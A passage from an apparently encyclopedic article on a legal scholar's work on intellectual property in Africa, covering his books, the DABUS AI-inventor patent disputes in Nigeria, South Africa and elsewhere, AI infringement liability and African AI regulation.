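His textbook with Olubiyi is practical and much broader in scope. Besides copyright, patents, designs and trade marks, Oriakhogba and Olubiyi (2023) discuss traditional knowledge, plant varieties, trade secrets and gender. The second edition covers Nigeria's new copyright and plant variety laws and has a chapter on digital technology, including whether a machine can be an author or inventor.

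Uzoamaka Emerole, who leads the intellectual property department at the law firm Dentons ACAS-Law in Lagos, reviewed the second edition for Afronomicslaw. In *Book Review*, Emerole (2023) praised the book's clarity and thought students, practitioners and businesses would find it useful. The review mostly describes the contents and contains no substantive criticism, so it is better evidence that a practising lawyer found the book useful than that its legal analysis is right.

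### Intellectual property and the Sustainable Development Goals

Oriakhogba's most recent book is the edited volume *Intellectual Property Rights and Sustainable Development Goals in Africa* (CRC Press, part of Taylor & Francis). The University of Cape Town announced it on 19 September 2025, and the Portobello Bookshop lists the hardback's publication date as 8 December. The editors date the Kigali summit that led to the book to November 2025, but this is probably a mistake, since many of the chapters must have existed before the September announcement.

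The Sustainable Development Goals are 17 targets that United Nations members set for 2030, in areas such as hunger, health and poverty. Oriakhogba and colleagues argue that intellectual property can help or hinder these goals, and that African countries need rules suited to their own circumstances. With Cathrine Makwara and Yeukai Mupangavanhu, Oriakhogba applied this argument to South African patents and public health. Patents can encourage companies to develop medicines, but they can also keep prices high by blocking competitors.

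Neither of the two reviewers in the Afronomicslaw symposium on the volume, Anthony Kakooza and Lineekela Ihuhua, simply praised it, although UCT's *Book Launch* (2026) lists both on the programme for its launch. The programme also shows that Oriakhogba had become coordinator of the University of the Western Cape's Innovation and Data Law Hub.

In *Book Review I*, Kakooza (2026) criticised a book co-edited by Oriakhogba for a "total imbalance" in favour of rights holders. He wanted more about how exceptions to intellectual property could serve education, health and the environment. The complaint is striking because Oriakhogba had spent years arguing for users of copyright works. It is also overstated, because the book has a chapter on patents in the public domain, and its chapters on medicines discuss compulsory licences, which let others make a patented drug without the owner's consent.

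Writing for Afronomicslaw, Ihuhua criticised the book's treatment of the AfCFTA protocol. She warned that African countries could lose the freedom to adapt their laws to their own needs if they align them with stricter global standards. A more flexible protocol would avoid this but might be harder to agree on, and she thought the book recognised the problem without resolving it. She also found that the book sometimes treated Africa as a single unit, although South Africa and Kenya face different problems from those of smaller economies.

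## Writing on AI inventors and AI regulation

Oriakhogba's earliest known publications on AI date from 2021, when he published two articles on inventorship, the legal status of being the inventor named in a patent application. Both deal with a test case that patent offices in Europe and the United States had decided in 2020. His Nigerian textbook with Olubiyi, also published in 2021, defines AI. It is unclear why he took up the subject.

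### DABUS and Nigerian patent law

The case concerns DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), an AI system that Stephen Thaler developed. Thaler says it produced two inventions without human help. One is a food container whose shape is based on fractal geometry. According to TechCentral's *In a world first, SA grants a patent listing an AI* (2021), the containers interlock, and robots can easily grasp and stack them. The other is a light that flashes to attract attention in an emergency. Thaler applied for patents in many countries, naming DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner.

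*Lessons for Nigeria*, by Adaka and Olubiyi, sets out Thaler's reasons for naming his machine, DABUS, as an inventor. He argued that doing so tells the public where an invention really came from and stops people from taking credit for it, and that patents would encourage companies to build inventive machines. He also compared DABUS to a child who acts through a legal representative, and argued that the patent could pass to him in that role. The comparison doesn't help him much, because a guardian who manages a child's patent does not become its owner.

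In *What if DABUS came to Africa?*, published in the *Business Law Review*, Oriakhogba considered how Nigerian law would treat a DABUS patent application. Nigeria belongs to the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets applicants seek patents in many countries through a single international filing. Thaler could therefore have applied in Nigeria by the same route he used elsewhere.

Nigeria's Patents and Designs Act of 1970 gives the patent to the "statutory inventor", the first person to file, which can be a company. The "true inventor", who came up with the invention, has a separate right to be named on the patent, and no contract can remove that right. Someone who helped without contributing anything inventive is not an inventor.

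Thaler could be the statutory inventor, but DABUS would have to be the true one. Oriakhogba objects that an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot hold rights or go to court, even if somebody left it off a patent. Adaka and Olubiyi add that a statutory inventor needs the true inventor's consent. They conclude that Nigerian law does not currently protect inventions that AI makes alone.

Their conclusion goes further than Oriakhogba's objection. The consent rule protects human inventors from people who try to patent their inventions without permission. If an invention has no human inventor, Thaler's application takes nothing from anyone, and a Nigerian court might let him have the patent because he filed first. DABUS's lack of legal personality is a good reason not to call it the true inventor, but it does not determine who should own what DABUS produces.

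### The South African patent

On 28 July 2021 the CIPC, South Africa's patent office, published a patent that covers both inventions and names DABUS as the inventor. According to Managing IP's *DABUS*, South Africa was the first country to issue such a patent.

The grant is poor evidence that South African law accepts AI inventors, because the CIPC does not examine the substance of applications. In many countries, an examiner compares each invention with earlier technology and decides whether it is new and not obvious to a specialist. The CIPC checks the forms and fees, and leaves these questions until somebody challenges the patent.

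In *DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia* (2021), Oriakhogba asked whether this patent and an Australian judgment in Thaler's favour could survive judicial scrutiny. According to Adaka and Olubiyi, he argued that both decisions were wrong because neither rested on a proper analysis of the statute.

Mupangavanhu (2025), in *Generative AI and South Africa's intellectual property law*, quotes Oriakhogba's explanation of how the patent application succeeded. He says the CIPC usually ignores whether the inventor and the applicant are qualified, and leaves that question to the Commissioner of Patents, a judge who hears patent disputes, if somebody applies to revoke the patent.

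The main problem is whether Thaler himself was entitled to apply. South Africa's Patents Act of 1978 allows applications from an inventor or from someone who has acquired the right to apply from the inventor. Thaler says he did not invent the container or the light, so he had to acquire the right from DABUS, which cannot own or transfer rights. The application form includes a declaration on this point. The South African law firm Adams & Adams reports in its *AI as Inventor Article* that the applicant crossed out the relevant part and that the registrar did not object.

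Mupangavanhu, citing Oriakhogba, also points to the Act's use of "he" and "she" for applicants as a sign that it means human inventors. This argument is weaker, since the people who drafted the Act in 1978 were probably not thinking about machines. The requirement to acquire the right from the inventor is a bigger obstacle for Thaler. The patent regulations let the registrar accept proof other than a signed transfer, so Thaler could offer his ownership of DABUS. But he would still have to show that DABUS, which has no legal rights, had a right to transfer to him.

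South African lawyers disagree about how far the CIPC was at fault. A December 2022 TechCentral article argues that the patent was deficient and that the CIPC should have rejected the application. Adams & Adams' *South African Patent Office's Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* is less critical, arguing that the treaties, laws and practices Thaler relied on left the office almost no room to question who the inventor was. The crossed-out declaration supports the critics, because an official could have noticed it without examining the invention.

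The patent appears to be still in force in 2026, with no reported revocation or lapse. It could last until 2039 if Thaler keeps paying the renewal fees. Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* notes that anyone may apply to revoke it, including on the ground that Thaler was not entitled to apply. However, a lawsuit is expensive, and few companies would bring one unless the patent interfered with their business.

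In *The Regents of the University of California & Others v Eurolab* (2026), which did not involve DABUS, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal considered whether a patent applicant's entitlement must exist on the date of filing or on the date of the application for revocation. The answer would make little difference to Thaler, because DABUS could not have transferred a right to him on either date.

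### Australia and other countries

The Australian judgment came in the same week as the South African patent. Australia's patent office had rejected Thaler's application, but a Federal Court judge held that it had confused who can own an invention with who can make one. He found nothing in the statute to stop a machine from being an inventor. He reasoned that Thaler would own whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf.

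This reasoning addresses the problem with the South African patent, since Thaler would not need DABUS to sign anything. But it did not last. In 2022 the Full Federal Court held that an AI system cannot be an inventor under Australian law, as Creamer Media's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines* (2022) reports. That November Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal. Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* describes this as the end of the road for the application there. The appeal judges had reached the same result as Oriakhogba, and courts in most other places did too:

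| Jurisdiction | What happened to Thaler's application |
|---|---|
| South Africa | The CIPC granted a patent in 2021 |
| Australia | A judge supported Thaler in 2021, but the appeal court overturned the ruling in 2022 |
| European Patent Office | The board of appeal rejected DABUS as inventor in 2021 |
| United States | The federal appeal court rejected DABUS as inventor in 2022 |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court rejected DABUS as inventor in 2023 |
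| Germany | The highest civil court required a human inventor in 2024, even if AI did most of the work |

The German approach is a practical compromise. Thaler could name himself as the inventor and get a patent without arguing about the legal status of machines. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who leads Thaler's campaign, objects to this kind of solution because it lets people take credit for inventions they did not make.

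### Should the law change?

In his second article, Oriakhogba asked whether recognising AI inventors "without reform" would undermine the idea that patents reward human creation. His criticism of the two decisions therefore does not rule out parliament changing the law, which some of his colleagues want.

Mupangavanhu, who works in Oriakhogba's department and later wrote a book chapter with him, agrees that South Africa's Act recognises only human inventors but wants a new law to protect inventions made by AI. Although an AI system does not need a reward, the people who build and use it may, and without patents they might keep useful inventions secret. Mupangavanhu would raise the standard for these patents, because AI could otherwise flood patent offices with trivial inventions.

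Mupangavanhu also worries about disclosure. An applicant must describe an invention clearly enough for a specialist to reproduce it, but often nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the applicant has to explain how the invention works, not how the inventor thought of it. A specialist could make Thaler's container from a good drawing without knowing anything about DABUS.

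To support this view, Mupangavanhu cites the AfCFTA protocol on intellectual property, which allows member states to protect "emerging technologies". However, that phrase more naturally covers AI itself than everything AI invents, since a food container is not an emerging technology just because a machine designed it.

Okorie, Oriakhogba's frequent co-author, opposed the South African grant on ethical grounds in The IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (2021). She argued that naming a human inventor identifies someone who can answer for the choices behind an invention and for any harm it does. Accountability is a reasonable aim, but patent law is an awkward way to achieve it, because a person injured by a dangerous container will normally sue the company that made or sold it, whoever the patent names as inventor.

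Adaka and Olubiyi also want legislation. In their abstract, they recommend accepting AI systems as inventors while giving the rights and liabilities to the systems' owners, but in their conclusion they suggest treating the owner or operator as the inventor. The second solution is simpler and fits better with Oriakhogba's view that a machine cannot hold rights.

### When AI infringes a patent

After writing about what AI might own, Oriakhogba turned to the harm it might cause. In *Situating liability for patent infringement by Artificial Intelligence Systems in South Africa*, Mukwevho and Oriakhogba (2024) asked who should be liable if an AI system infringes somebody else's patent. They approached the question through causation in delict, the South African law of civil wrongs. Causation concerns whether a person's conduct led to the harm closely enough to make that person liable.

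Several people may contribute to a patent infringement when AI is involved. Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to design a molecule that a competitor has already patented. The developer built the system, an employee typed the request and the company made the drug. A court would have to decide whose conduct was enough to make them liable. In an ordinary case, the company would be the obvious defendant because it made and sold the product.

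Mukwevho and Oriakhogba also assume that developing and training AI inevitably involves access to information that patents protect, perhaps without the owner's permission. This assumption needs care because patent offices publish patents so that others can learn from them, and reading a patent does not infringe it. The owner's exclusive right covers activities such as making, using and selling the invention. Training on patent documents therefore raises a different problem from training on copyright works.

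Adaka and Olubiyi would make the owner or operator of the AI system liable. They also suggest that a court could ban an infringing system for a set period, which they compare to a prison sentence. In practice, such a ban would punish the company that depends on the system.

### Copyright in works that AI creates

Oriakhogba has also discussed AI and copyright in an episode of the Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law's *SAIL Series*, a podcast focused on Africa. The conversation covered DABUS, the positions in China, Australia and South Africa, and the Nigerian Copyright Act.

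Adaka and Olubiyi explain how Nigeria's 1988 Act, which has since been replaced, applied to a song that an AI system wrote alone. The Act required enough effort to give a work an original character, and the song might have met that test. But the author had to be a human or a legal body such as a company, so the song would have had no author and no copyright.

British law avoids this result by treating the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years. Adaka and Olubiyi recommend a similar rule for Nigeria. Such a rule would give companies a reason to invest in AI-generated music, but it could leave Nigerian songwriters competing with large amounts of cheap copyrighted material.

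### Home-grown rules for AI

Oriakhogba's broadest work on AI is *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa* (Ncube, Oriakhogba and colleagues, 2023), which he edited with his doctoral supervisors, Ncube and Schonwetter, and with Isaac Rutenberg, a former patent lawyer. Its 16 chapters cover subjects from farming and mining to elections and consumer credit. The four editors wrote the first and last chapters together.

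The editors believe AI could help African economies but point out how little investment the continent attracts. They put investment in African AI at about $17.5 million in 2019, and investment worldwide at $91.9 billion in 2022. They also misdescribe a forecast of $15.7 trillion for 2030, once as investment and once as the size of the AI market. Their source, the consultancy PwC, was estimating how much AI could add to the world economy.

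The editors accept that several African governments have AI strategies or research centres, and that the African Union adopted a digital strategy in 2020. But they repeat a criticism from an article by Rachel Adams and three co-authors, who call the use of existing laws and policies to deal with AI "piecemeal". This approach makes it hard for governments to get companies to use AI responsibly. For example, a lender whose software unfairly rejects women might face separate rules on privacy, credit and discrimination, with no authority responsible for the software itself.

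Their remedy is home-grown regulation, with African governments consulting openly, keeping their rules flexible and designing them around local needs instead of copying European models. Mining rules, for instance, should deal with the many small-scale miners who use basic tools. Energy policy has to start with the many households that still cook with firewood and use candles for light, because AI can do little for people without modern energy.

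They also look outside Africa. They discuss a study of AI regulation in eight jurisdictions, including the European Union, the United States and China, and recommend principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, as a guide for labour law. They are more cautious about regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under supervision for a limited time, because these can put commercial interests ahead of consumer protection. The European Union shares many of their general aims, such as privacy and less bias. Their approach is home-grown mainly in how they apply these aims and what they prioritise.

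One priority is access. The editors want to balance protecting AI technology with letting people use it, but they would give "pre-eminence" to rules that promote access because African developers need large datasets. They base this on chapters by two other contributors. Hanani Hlomani argues that African data laws do too little to make data available, secure and usable across different systems, and Okorie argues that exceptions to intellectual property rights can help countries use AI for development. The priority also fits Oriakhogba's argument for a right to research.

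The general preference for access has limits. The editors want indigenous communities to control data about their own knowledge and to be paid when others use it commercially. In healthcare, they would put protecting human rights ahead of fears that regulation might slow innovation. A developer who wanted medical records or recordings of traditional healers could therefore not rely on the preference for access. The editors do not say how a regulator should decide less obvious cases, such as a collection of public social media posts in a minority language.

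They also leave African governments to choose between one general AI law and separate rules for each sector. This is understandable in a book about a whole continent, since a small country may not have the staff to run a new AI regulator. But it fits poorly with their complaint about piecemeal policy, because separate rules for banks, hospitals and mines could easily recreate that problem unless a central body coordinated them. Their argument therefore supports at least a short general law, with more detailed rules for particular sectors.

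South Africa has not yet settled its approach. In October, Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that a redrafted national AI policy was due before cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised. The public can comment only after that.
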